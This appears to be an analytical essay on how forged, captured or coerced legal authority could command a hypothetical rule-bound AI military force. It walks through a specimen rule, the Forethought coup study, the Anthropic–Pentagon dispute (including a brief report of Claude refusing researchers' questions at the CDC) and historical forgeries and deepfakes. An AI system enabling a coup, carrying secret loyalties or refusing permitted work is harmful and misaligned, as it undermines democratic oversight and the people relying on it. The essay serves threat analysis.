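# How a faction could use false or captured legal authority to command a rule-bound AI force

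## Authority conditions and how they can be met on paper

A coup d'état is the seizure of state power by a small group that uses or threatens force outside the lawful procedure for changing governments. The group needs the cooperation of armed people, and it can come from the army, a rival faction in the capital, or the government itself. A sitting leader who turns the forces under his command on the legislature or the courts carries out an executive coup.

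Armed AI systems could one day do the work of human soldiers, and building legal limits into them would be one way to keep plotters from using them. A rule-bound AI force is a set of armed AI systems that act on an order whenever it satisfies set conditions, without a human soldier deciding whether to comply. An authority condition is a condition that must hold before the force treats an order as binding. A legal trigger is the event or document that satisfies an authority condition, such as a court ruling, a proclamation or an oath of office.

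A faction may be able to take command of a rule-bound AI force by manufacturing a trigger that its software checks for, one that is correct in form but false or captured in substance. Such a force should still be harder to take over than an army that follows a popular general. No country fields a rule-bound AI force, so this concern rests on inference from political history, law and the way existing software handles authority.

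### Why coups have needed soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even a dictator depends on other people to use force, run the state and keep the economy going. A plotter depends above all on soldiers, and in mature democracies soldiers rarely help, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation probably matters as much as the loyalty, since an officer who is tempted to join a coup has to assume that other battalions will stay out or come to arrest him.

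Where that expectation fails, a small force can be enough to seize power. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening, and they often succeed by making victory look inevitable, so that nobody resists. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Soldiers are therefore an uneven safeguard, and a country whose officers seize power every decade might reasonably prefer machines that obey only lawful orders.

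Davidson and his co-authors worry about the opposite case, in which a stable democracy automates its army and loses a check it had stopped noticing, the need for human support. If autonomous systems could control robots and drones that fully replace soldiers, and a military deployed them widely, one person could in principle carry out a coup alone. A few battalions' worth of machines might be enough. They describe four routes to such a coup: a command structure that makes the systems loyal to one person, secret loyalties planted by a developer, hacking, and a covert build-up of new forces. The rule-bound force resembles the first, but its systems are loyal to no individual. They follow their conditions exactly, so a faction can command them by satisfying those conditions.

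All of this depends on AI much more capable than anything available when the study was written, as it acknowledges. The study reports broad disagreement about whether and when AI will surpass human experts, and adds that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years. The historical half of the argument is better supported than the forecast, though the study treats it briefly.

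### The proposal that AI systems follow the law

The first candidate rule in Forethought's table is that AI systems should follow the law. Developers would train them to refuse to help break it, including in military coups and illegal cyber operations. The rule would be written into model specs, the documents that describe how a developer intends its AI to behave, and into the contracts governments use to buy AI. Most of the other candidate rules address one route to a coup, but this one is meant to help against every route, alongside measures such as dividing command of military AI among several officials.

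The proposal responds to pressure that Davidson and his co-authors expect from heads of state, who are usually the formal heads of their armed forces and so have a respectable reason to ask that military systems obey them. In one of their scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. The robots then carry out illegal orders in some circumstances.

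The study acknowledges several weaknesses in legal rules for AI systems. Laws conflict and leave gaps, and the study has no settled answer for what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal. A system may lack the context to judge an order, and some steps towards a coup break no law. Rules that are too cautious reduce productivity, which makes it easier for a power-seeking leader to remove them. The study also gives a warning that applies directly to manufactured triggers: a commander planning a coup might use AI to help him "craft justifications" good enough to get the military's own systems to support him.

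Davidson and his co-authors also note that present military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for legality. To reduce the risk of coups, they would want autonomous systems to judge legality for themselves and sometimes refuse orders, even when a commander insists that the order is legal. They expect people to be reluctant to trust a machine with that judgment.

If the system weighs legality for itself, a leader can try to sway it with a well-made legal memorandum. If the defence ministry does not trust the system to weigh legality, the obvious substitute is a checklist, and a leader can arrange to meet its items on paper. Lawyers describe a similar choice between rules, which fix in advance what counts, and standards, which leave it to judgement. An institution that wanted predictable machines would probably turn "follow the law" into a set of fixed rules.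 This is an inference, and the study itself recommends something closer to judgement.

A checklist also helps a plotter because its conditions are definite, so anyone who knows them can work out beforehand what would satisfy them. The study predicts that leaders with privileged access to powerful AI will use it to find legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards, and a short list of conditions gives them much less to search than a constitution does.

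### A specimen rule

An example makes the problem easier to examine. Suppose a country's AI force acts on an order to deploy inside the country only if:

1. the order carries a valid credential;
2. the sender holds the office that may give it;
3. an emergency is lawfully in force; and
4. no competent court has forbidden the deployment.

No state has adopted this rule, and a real one would be longer. Even this short version is stricter than plain obedience to the commander-in-chief, because it also involves a legal state of emergency and the courts.

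The designers want the force to act when three facts, F1 to F3, are true and a fourth, F4 (that a ban exists), is false. The software has access only to evidence of these facts, E1 to E4, so it checks whether E1, E2 and E3 are present and E4 is absent. Anyone who can make any of this evidence misrepresent the fact it stands for has a way to misuse the force.

The first condition is a valid credential, which is a code, key or signature that shows that a message came from an authorised sender. The machine would receive the order with, say, a digital signature, and would test the signature against a key it already holds. Even a very strong test would establish only that somebody with access to the key signed this exact message. A thief may have signed it, or the right official may have signed it under threat or without understanding what it was. In each case, the document falsely presents the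 order as a decision that its supposed author freely made.

To check who holds an office, the force would need a record, perhaps an entry in an official register, a certified election result or a notice that an oath has taken place. The person or body that writes the record may name someone whom nobody appointed, or someone who took the oath while the rightful holder was alive, fit and held under guard. An out-of-date record could also lead the force to ignore the lawful president after a genuine but sudden succession.

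A programmer has to replace the word "lawfully" in the emergency clause with conditions a machine can test: a proclamation exists, it bears the right signature, it cites a statute, it has not expired, and perhaps the legislature has voted. A proclamation can meet all these conditions even if the riot, invasion or sabotage it describes never happened. The force might have its own sensors, but much of its information about events across the country would come from the same government that wanted the emergency. In one of Forethought's scenarios, which would satisfy the specimen rule, a head of state arranges a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, attributes it to a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.

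Unlike the other clauses, the court clause is satisfied by an absence, since the machine would only have to find no ban in its feed of court orders. The lack of a ban could mean that the deployment is lawful, but it could also mean that nobody has had time to sue, that the judges are in custody, or that the feed is down. The clause as written does not distinguish between these cases. Where a ban does exist, a faction would need something that appears to cancel it, either a fabricated ruling or a real one from judges it has installed or frightened. The word "competent" adds another difficulty, since someone has to tell the machine which courts have authority over which questions.

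The same clause could also help a faction that wants the force to do nothing. If plotters have historically won by keeping the rest of the army out of the fight, a false court order that freezes a lawful government's machines might be as useful to them as commanding those machines. This is also an inference, but a fairly direct one.

### Forgery and capture

A faction can falsify evidence by forgery or by capture. In a forgery, the triggering event never happened, and the file sent to the AI records, for example, an order no president gave or a ruling from a court that never sat. In a capture, the event did happen, but through a body or office the faction controls. For example, real judges may have issued a real ruling after the faction chose them, installed them as replacements, or threatened their families.

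The distinction between forged and captured authority matters mostly for verification. The natural defence against forgery is to confirm the order through a channel or person the sender does not control. If someone telephones the court, the clerk will find no record of a forged ruling, but a clerk at a captured court will find the ruling and truthfully confirm it. Stronger signatures and better-protected registers therefore make forgery harder without making capture any harder. They may even make capture more useful, because a force that trusts its authentication completely will trust any order a captured institution issues.

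Forgery and capture also seem likely to work on different timescales. A forgery has to hold up only until somebody checks it, which may be long enough if the force moves in minutes. Capturing a court or an electoral commission usually takes much longer and happens partly in public, so opponents get some warning, but the result lasts.

Coercion is hard to classify. A judge who signs a ruling at gunpoint has not decided anything in the ordinary sense, but the signature is hers and the ruling is in the court's register. Coercion belongs with capture because the usual checks confirm the ruling. A staged emergency also belongs with capture when the genuine office-holder proclaims it, because the proclamation is real and only the reasons for it are false.

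| Clause | Forgery | Capture | Sitting head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Signature from a stolen key | Genuine key-holder signs for the faction | Has it already |
| Office | False entry in the register | Legislature under guard swears in the faction's candidate | Has it already |
| Emergency | Proclamation that nobody issued | Real proclamation that rests on a staged attack | Can often proclaim it alone |
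| No court ban | Fabricated ruling that lifts a ban | Installed judges decline to impose one | Depends on the judges |

The last column is the most troubling. A sitting head of state who wants to use the force against the legislature already has a valid credential and a valid title to office, so a fraud detector will find nothing wrong. Where the constitution lets him proclaim an emergency alone, his own signature satisfies the third clause. Only a court order forbidding the deployment in time could then stop him, and the fourth clause counts as satisfied if the force has heard of no such order.

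An outsider has much more to do. A colonel, a party faction, a foreign intelligence service or an executive at the company that built the systems would have to manufacture the credential and the title to office, and probably the emergency as well. Each attempt gives somebody another chance to notice. Other people start with part of what they need. A defence minister may have access to a credential without holding the office that the rule requires, and a vice-president may have an arguable claim to the office without the credential. Because they have less to manufacture, they are more dangerous to the rule than their formal rank suggests.

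The specimen rule guards decently against outsiders but poorly against incumbents. Forethought places heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, along with military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and the rule restrains heads of state least. A defender of the rule could fairly reply that voters elected the incumbent, that most emergencies are real, and that a force that second-guessed every elected president would itself be dangerous. But the rule cannot distinguish a president who faces an insurrection from one who has invented it, because both submit the same paperwork. Adding more signatories helps only to the extent that they are independent of the president.

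### American policy in late 2026

These questions are closest to practical in the United States, where the military still says that humans make the final decisions when it uses AI (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But the trend is towards more autonomy. In June 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that the president had instructed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. On 30 September, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two weeks later he said that each of the services would set up a component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare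 Command*).

The main policy on autonomous weapons has been Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the department has revised the directive since. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon's definitions need an update, which suggests that the old definitions were still in use then.

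Even at full strength, the directive addresses a different problem from the one behind the specimen rule. It requires human judgement over the use of force, and a commander who orders a thousand machines to surround a parliament is exercising that judgement. The directive does not require soldiers who might refuse him. It is also internal policy, which the department's own leaders can change. Forethought, writing about companies, points out that internal policies are easier to establish than laws and easier to remove.

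### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The condition that an AI system be used only lawfully has already been the subject of a bitter contract dispute in the United States. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out largely undisputed facts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its usage policy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contract terms. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

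In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he gave the company until the afternoon of the 27th to agree. In a social media post that day, the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. Several agencies began to comply the same day.

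The two sides disagreed about whether lawfulness was a sufficient limit on how the military could use AI. Anthropic thought that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a use might be lawful only because legislators had not foreseen it. It also thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing. Hegseth wanted access for every lawful purpose and told the company that its competitors would never hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued on constitutional grounds in an April post, quoted by Fox News, that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) objected that a critical supplier creates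 operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

The government's objection has some merit. Nobody elected Anthropic, and Forethought counts the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage a coup, so a supplier's veto would only move the risk of abuse from the government to the company. But a clause that permits "all lawful uses" does not name anyone to decide which uses are lawful. In practice the user decides first, through its own lawyers, and a court may decide later if somebody is able to sue. This suggests that a rule-bound force told to act if an order is lawful would tend to act if the people giving the order had concluded that it was lawful.

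The litigation that followed shows how widely competent judges can differ on such a question. The department had acted under two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation was arbitrary. The statute before her, section 3252 of Title 10, sets a few authority conditions. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult the relevant officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. The file contained a recommendation reciting the consultation, a signed determination and letters to the committees. A machine that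 checked only for these three documents would have found them all, but would have missed that nothing in the file showed which less intrusive measures anyone had considered. The department also conceded procedural errors, some of which a longer checklist might have caught.

On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the opposite way by two votes to one on the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority required only that the Secretary's judgement be reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency.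 Judge Lin had considered refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the briefs call the CDC incident. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that nothing in the record showed dissatisfaction with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

Differences between the statutes explain part of the gap. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that section 3252 refers to risk from an "adversary", whereas FASCSA covers "any person", so the majority did not need to find hostile intent. Other differences went beyond the statutory text. The majority treated the department's failure to follow FASCSA's mandatory advance procedures as harmless, while Judge Lin held that the errors in her case were not harmless. The majority also concluded that the order came from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term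 and was unconnected to its public advocacy. Federal judges considering the same underlying events therefore disagreed about the government's real reason for acting. The emergency clause of the specimen rule would require a machine to tell a real reason from a pretext with far less time and a thinner record.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, after the appeal ruling, the government could use the act against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal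 question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No ruling on the request was public by early December.

In the meantime, a permanent injunction from a California court blocks one designation, and a judgment from a Washington court upholds the other. Contractors can handle this because their lawyers can read both statutes and work out which contracts each decision affects. The specimen rule's court clause has a single field, which records whether a competent court has forbidden the action. For the exclusion of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the correct entry would have been both yes and no.

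## Forged and deepfaked orders

Programmers can test for a valid credential far more exactly than for a lawful emergency or a competent court, so the first clause of the specimen rule ought to be the easiest to enforce. Modern methods of authenticating messages are also much better than those armies used in the past. But a credential verifies only part of what a receiver needs to know about an order, and forgers have succeeded by exploiting what it doesn't verify.

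### What a digital signature settles

The recipient of an order can check who sent it, whether anybody altered it on the way, whether it is fresh, and whether the sender has authority to order this particular act.

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the officer keeps secret and a public key that the force stores. To sign an order *m*, the officer's device computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) and sends *m* and *s* together. The force then computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns true or false. The result is false if anyone has changed even one character of *m*. In a sound scheme, nobody without the private key can, in any practical amount of computing time, find an *s* that verifies for an order the officer never signed, even after collecting thousands of signed orders.

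A digital signature shows whether an order has been altered, provided that everything important is inside the signed text. It is less reliable as proof of who sent the order. A thief may have the private key, and the force relies on a directory to link that key to, say, the defence minister. Anyone who can edit the directory can make a stranger's signature count as the minister's without breaking any cryptography. Something similar happened in 2011, when an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the keys of websites, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and web browsers accepted them.

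Anyone who records a signed order can send it again later, because the signature stays valid and does not show when the order was meant to apply. If the president signed an order in March to send machines into a flooded city, it would still verify in November. To prevent this, designers can put a serial number and an expiry time inside the signed text, or the force can reply to an order with a random number that the president's office must sign together with the order. The random number is the stronger method because nobody can prepare the signed answer in advance, but it needs a working two-way line, which plotters may have cut.

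A valid signature does not prove that the signer had authority to give the order. A transport minister's signature verifies as well as a president's, so the force needs an up-to-date table of which office may order which act. If a president dismisses his defence minister at nine and the change reaches the force at noon, the minister can still command it for three hours.

| Check | What the signature alone shows | What else the force needs |
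|---|---|---|
| Identity | Somebody used a particular private key | An honest directory of keys, and the right person in control of the key |
| Alteration | Nobody has changed the signed text | The whole order inside the signed text |
| Freshness | Nothing | A serial number, an expiry time or a random challenge |
| Authority for the act | Nothing | A current table of offices and their powers |

### Forgeries that worked

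On 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a long record of theft and forgery, put on a second-hand Prussian Guards captain's uniform. He stopped four grenadiers and their sergeant near their barracks and told them to come with him. He sent the sergeant away, collected six more soldiers from a shooting range and went by train to Köpenick, a town east of Berlin. On his orders, the soldiers occupied the town hall and arrested the mayor and the treasurer. Voigt signed a receipt for about 4,000 marks of the town's funds and left with the money.

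The soldiers' only evidence that Voigt was an officer was his uniform. Nobody checked whether he had the authority to arrest the mayor, although it is far from obvious that a captain does. By one account from the time, the mayor did ask for a warrant, and Voigt pointed to the soldiers' bayonets. He also told the local police to stop telephone calls to Berlin for an hour, so that nobody in Köpenick could phone a real officer there to check. The police found him ten days later because a former cellmate informed on him.

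The Köpenick case counts somewhat in favour of machines. The grenadiers were free to doubt Voigt but followed him anyway, while an AI force that required a signed order would presumably have ignored him.

A 2013 forgery in Florida is more worrying for a rule-bound force, because much of the process it passed through was genuine. Joseph Jenkins and Charles Walker were serving life sentences for murder when someone filed papers about them with the Orange County clerk of courts. The papers included forged motions from a prosecutor to correct their "illegal" sentences and forged orders from Chief Circuit Judge Belvin Perry granting the motions, according to ABA Journal's *Prison releases 2 convicted murderers after forged court documents reduce their sentences*. The clerk's office apparently processed the documents as routine paperwork and passed them to the Florida Department of Corrections,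 which released Jenkins on 27 September and Walker on 8 October. Perry said afterwards that several red flags should have been noticed.

No one checked the papers with the judge or the prosecutor named on them. The prosecutor's office learned that the men were free only when a relative of one of the victims got in touch, according to WFTV's *State attorney unaware of killers' mistaken release until victim's family came forward*. By then both men had gone to the county jail to register as felons, as released prisoners do, and left again (Hernández, Weiner and Curtis, *Policy changes announced as manhunt continues for escaped killers*, Orlando Sentinel, 2013). Officers recaptured them that weekend at a motel in Panama City, after what ABA Journal's *Captured* describes as a tip from a close associate.

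A telephone call to the clerk would not have exposed this forgery, because the forgers had planted the order in the court's own records and the clerk would have confirmed it in good faith. A digital signature from the clerk's office would have made the forgeries more convincing, because the office would have signed them along with everything else. A rule-bound force that took court orders from an official feed would probably have the same weakness, and only a check that reached the judge would fix it. Jenkins and Walker were not the first to try this. Authorities suspected at least seven people of trying to leave Florida's state prisons with forged papers since 2009, according to ABA Journal's *7 prisoners may have used phony court papers in escape attempts*, and one man briefly got out in 2009 on papers that dismissed the charges against him.

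Forged emergency data requests exploit a procedure that deliberately relaxes the usual checks. American police normally need a subpoena or a warrant to get a customer's records from a technology company. In an emergency, an officer can instead attest that someone will suffer serious harm or die unless the company answers at once, and no court reviews the request. In March 2022 Krebs on Security, a news site about computer crime, reported that hackers were breaking into the email accounts of police departments and governments to send such requests. Bloomberg reported the same week that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to impostors in mid-2021.

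The method spread. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were selling stolen government accounts, and cited a seller who claimed to hold accounts from more than 25 countries. In these cases the email address serves as a credential, and it is often genuine. The companies had no way to confirm that the officer who owned the account had written the message, or that some authority behind the officer had approved it.

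Companies have little time to check whether an emergency request for customer data is forged. Krebs on Security (2024) describes a choice between leaking a customer's records to a criminal and refusing a request on which a life may depend. Verizon received more than 127,000 demands from law enforcement in the second half of 2023, including over 36,000 emergency requests, and provided records in about 90 per cent of cases. Most of those demands were presumably genuine, so the compliance rate doesn't measure how many forgeries got through. Better evidence comes from Kodex, a company that screens such requests. Of the 1,597 emergency requests it processed in a year, 485 failed a second round of verification, though a request can fail for reasons other than fraud.

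Companies sometimes catch forged requests. PayPal refused one that cited a child trafficking investigation, complete with a case number and a legal code. The FBI advises reviewers to look for doctored signatures and for laws that do not fit the country the request comes from, and to contact the sender and the originating authority if they have doubts. Contacting the authority is more useful, because a message to a hacked account reaches the thief. Criminals also target screening services, and some claim to sell accounts on Kodex. Kodex gives higher ratings to officials with a long history of valid requests, so an experienced officer's account would presumably be the most useful to a thief.

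Matt Donahue, the founder of Kodex, told Krebs on Security that some companies now worry about fake requests to freeze a customer's account. A freeze requires little of the company, and an impostor can use it to build trust before returning with a request to seize the money. Similarly, a faction that wanted a rule-bound force to stay out of its way might find that a forged order to do nothing attracts less scrutiny than a forged order to attack, though this is an inference from a much smaller kind of fraud.

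The emergency requests are directly relevant to the specimen rule because a legal emergency is one of its conditions, and an emergency is also the usual reason for checking everything else less carefully. The machines would not fear being responsible for deaths, but their designers would, and the designers would decide how long the force may wait for confirmation before it acts.

### Deepfaked faces and voices

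On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a deepfake video on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. The video used AI to imitate President Volodymyr Zelensky's face and voice, and showed him telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not sit quite right on the body and the voice sounded wrong. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video, and Zelensky quickly published a denial. There seems to be no record of any unit surrendering because of the video.

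The clip was crude, and a better one would be easy to make now, but its quality may not have been the main reason it failed. Soldiers do not normally receive orders from a television station's website, and the president it imitated was free and able to respond within hours. A faction that held the real president incommunicado could prevent him from denying a fake order, and if it also controlled the army's channels, it could send the order through them.

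The most recent well-documented impersonation of a senior official apparently needed no deepfake. Biddle (2026), in *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters*, reported on 11 November that two Russians who call themselves Vovan and Lexus had posed as Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, on a call with OpenAI's national security staff. They first approached a real Ukrainian official in San Francisco, who believed them and helped to arrange the introduction. Mint's *Russian pranksters trick 3 senior OpenAI officials in 17-minute call* (2026) adds that the false Umerov kept his camera off, and that two of the three OpenAI staff said they had met the real Umerov. The staff discussed military uses of AI with him for 17 minutes. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the call was a prank, according to its statement in Business Today's *Russian pranksters fooled 3 senior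 OpenAI officials*.

The real official's introduction seems to have given the pranksters much of their credibility, as the clerk's file did for the forgers in Florida. Earlier meetings with Umerov did not protect the staff either, and may have made them less careful.

Deepfakes have also impersonated serving commanders. In October 2026 the Indian Army exposed a deepfake video in which Lieutenant General Girish Kalia, who commands one of its corps, appeared to admit that China had taken territory in Arunachal Pradesh and that his troops were short of supplies. Asianet Newsable's *Indian Army Debunks Deepfake Video Targeting Lt Gen Girish Kalia* explains that someone had laid a cloned voice over footage of a press briefing he gave in 2023. The video contained false claims but no order. Publicly documented cases of troops obeying a deepfaked order are hard to find, although an army deceived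 by one would have good reason not to disclose it.

People who control money have obeyed forged instructions. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) describes a Zoom call in which a fake prime minister of Singapore helped to defraud a man of US$3.8 million.

A face or a voice is weak evidence that an order is genuine because it is public. Anyone can collect hours of a president's speeches and train software on them, whereas a well-kept private key never leaves its device. A copied key can also be replaced, unlike a face. More important, a face has no mathematical connection to the words that go with it. The footage of General Kalia was real, so viewers could correctly recognise him and still be misled by the false message. A digital signature covers the exact text and fails verification if anyone changes it. Software that reads documents without checking a signature has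 the same weakness as a human viewer, as a Wall Street Journal test with an AI-run vending machine suggests.

One disadvantage of credentials is that a thief with a stolen key can produce a signature identical to the owner's, whereas a bad imitation may be detected.

A rule-bound force could refuse to take orders by video, but deepfakes could still move it indirectly by deceiving the person who holds the signing key. American prosecutors have charged three men over a scheme that allegedly used AI to imitate company executives and obtained $129 million. ITPro's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* reports that, according to the charges, a false chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential transaction and suggested contacting a lawyer working on it, who was also an impostor. An employee who did so would have received what looked like a second confirmation,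 but it would have come from the same fraudsters. In the same way, a minister deceived by a fake video call from the president could sign a deployment order with a genuine key, and the force would have no sign that anything was wrong.

A faction could also use fabricated video to fake the emergency that justifies its order. In a NATO exercise in late 2025, experienced planners received accurate reports along with a false news video about a fictional region, and ordered military action there because of the video (Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*). This account calls for some caution because it comes from Reality Defender, which made the video and sells deepfake detection software. If it is roughly right, requiring a human officer to approve orders to the machines would not give much protection against such a video.

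### Operation Valkyrie

Better signatures would probably not have stopped the orders issued in the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944, because the plotters sent them through the army's own channels and drew on an emergency plan that Hitler had approved.

Valkyrie was a plan to use the Replacement Army, the training and garrison troops inside Germany, against an internal emergency such as a rising by forced labourers. General Friedrich Olbricht, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg and other officers in the resistance reworked it so that the same troops could seize ministries, radio stations and SS offices. Hitler's death would give them the reason they needed to activate it. Stauffenberg was chief of staff to General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Replacement Army and could activate the plan.

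Shortly before one in the afternoon, Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. He flew back to Berlin convinced that Hitler was dead. Olbricht asked Fromm to issue the Valkyrie orders, but Fromm telephoned Hitler's headquarters first and refused after Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel told him that Hitler was alive. The plotters sent the orders from Fromm's headquarters anyway and locked him up when he tried to stop them. They announced by teleprinter that Hitler was dead, that a clique of party leaders was trying to exploit the situation, and that the army was taking over executive power.

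Major Otto Ernst Remer commanded the guard battalion in Berlin. He sealed off the government quarter on the orders of the city's commandant, who was in the plot. Lieutenant Hans Hagen, an officer with the battalion, was suspicious and went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Remer followed him there at about seven that evening. Goebbels called Hitler's headquarters and handed Remer the telephone. Hitler asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer, who had met Hitler when he received a decoration some months earlier, said that he did. Hitler ordered him to put down the revolt. The battalion then moved against the plotters, and soon after midnight a firing squad shot Stauffenberg, Olbricht and two others.

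Suppose a rule-bound force, following something like the specimen rule, had been in the guard battalion's place. The order would have arrived over the proper network from the headquarters entitled to send it. An approved emergency plan existed, and no court had forbidden its use. The order would have passed the checks for identity, alteration and freshness. The check for authority is less clear, because Fromm had refused, but his refusal would have mattered only if someone had told the force about it. The machines would probably have sealed off the government quarter and kept it sealed. Plotters in Turkey also used the army's own message system in 2016.

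Remer's check worked because he went outside the chain of command that had given him the order. General Erich Fellgiebel, the army's chief of signals and a fellow plotter, was supposed to cut off communications with Hitler's headquarters but only partly succeeded. If he had fully succeeded, neither Fromm nor Remer could have got an answer. A telephone call could also settle the question of whether Hitler was alive. It would have been much less useful if the plotters had invented a conspiracy among party leaders that didn't involve Hitler.

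This kind of check would be less reliable today because software can imitate a voice. Remer identified Hitler by his voice, on a line that Goebbels had arranged, and Goebbels badly needed him to believe the call was real. An officer today could ask headquarters to sign a random number with the leader's key, but a valid signature would show only that somebody there had the key. If the leader had died, the aides who kept the key could answer for him.

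Remer's check on the false orders in the July 1944 plot against Hitler almost came too late. He had already obeyed them for some hours, and he went to Goebbels partly because a lieutenant had become suspicious. The check also helped keep Hitler in power. A procedure that confirms who holds authority protects whoever holds it, so the same safeguard that would defend an elected government against a false report would have helped defeat the German resistance. Supporters of rule-bound forces have to accept this or give the machines some way to judge whether a regime deserves to survive, which few governments would agree to.

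### Insiders with genuine keys

Stauffenberg needed to forge little because he worked in the office that issued the orders, knew its forms, and gave the signals staff no obvious reason to doubt him. Today, a military aide, duty officer or official in a minister's private office would be in a similar position if they handled the minister's credential or prepared the messages he signs. A busy minister may well approve orders without reading them closely. The engineers who maintain the directory of keys are also insiders, and they could enrol a new key without a minister's signature.

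Insiders can also send false information up a genuine channel, leading honest superiors to issue orders based on it. The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories*, which draws on a Financial Times investigation, reports that Russian units have exaggerated their gains in Ukraine, partly with manipulated video. In October 2026 commanders told Vladimir Putin that they had taken Dobropillia, and the defence ministry released footage of soldiers waving flags there. At least one clip appears to be altered, and Ukrainian forces still held positions in the town in November. An unnamed person familiar with Putin's thinking told the newspaper that claims grow as they pass from colonel to general to the general staff, and that new orders are then based on holding ground the troops no longer hold. Signing every report would not prevent this, because the officers sending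 the reports are who they claim to be.

Designers can require several people to confirm an order, which makes a lone insider's task harder. Fromm's headquarters shows how much this protection depends on whether the confirmers work for the same office. Designers can also have the force keep a permanent record of every signed order, so that investigators can trace each one to a key. A duty officer who expects to face an inquiry may then hesitate, but the record is a much weaker deterrent against a minister or president who signs with his own key and expects to control the inquiry.

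## Court rulings that are fabricated, captured or coerced

The specimen rule relies on its fourth clause, the one about court bans, to protect against a sitting president. If designers strengthened that clause by telling the force to obey the country's highest court whenever anyone disputes an order, whoever controlled the court would control the force. The change might seem reasonable because settling such disputes is the court's job.

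Governments and generals have often obtained the rulings they wanted. They can forge a ruling, fill the court with their own people, or seize power first and then have frightened judges approve it.

### Forged rulings

Forgery is the easiest of these to guard against. If each of a court's five judges held a private key, the force could reject any ruling signed by fewer than three of them. A forger would then have to steal three keys, whereas the Florida prison forgers only had to get their papers into the clerk's file. Any judge who heard of a false ruling could publish a signed denial. A real ruling also normally has a petition, named parties and lawyers behind it, and lawyers named in a forged one would notice that they had never argued the case.

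These checks work only while the judges are free to speak. They also depend on a list of the five judges, and a faction that captures the court changes that list.

### El Salvador, 2021

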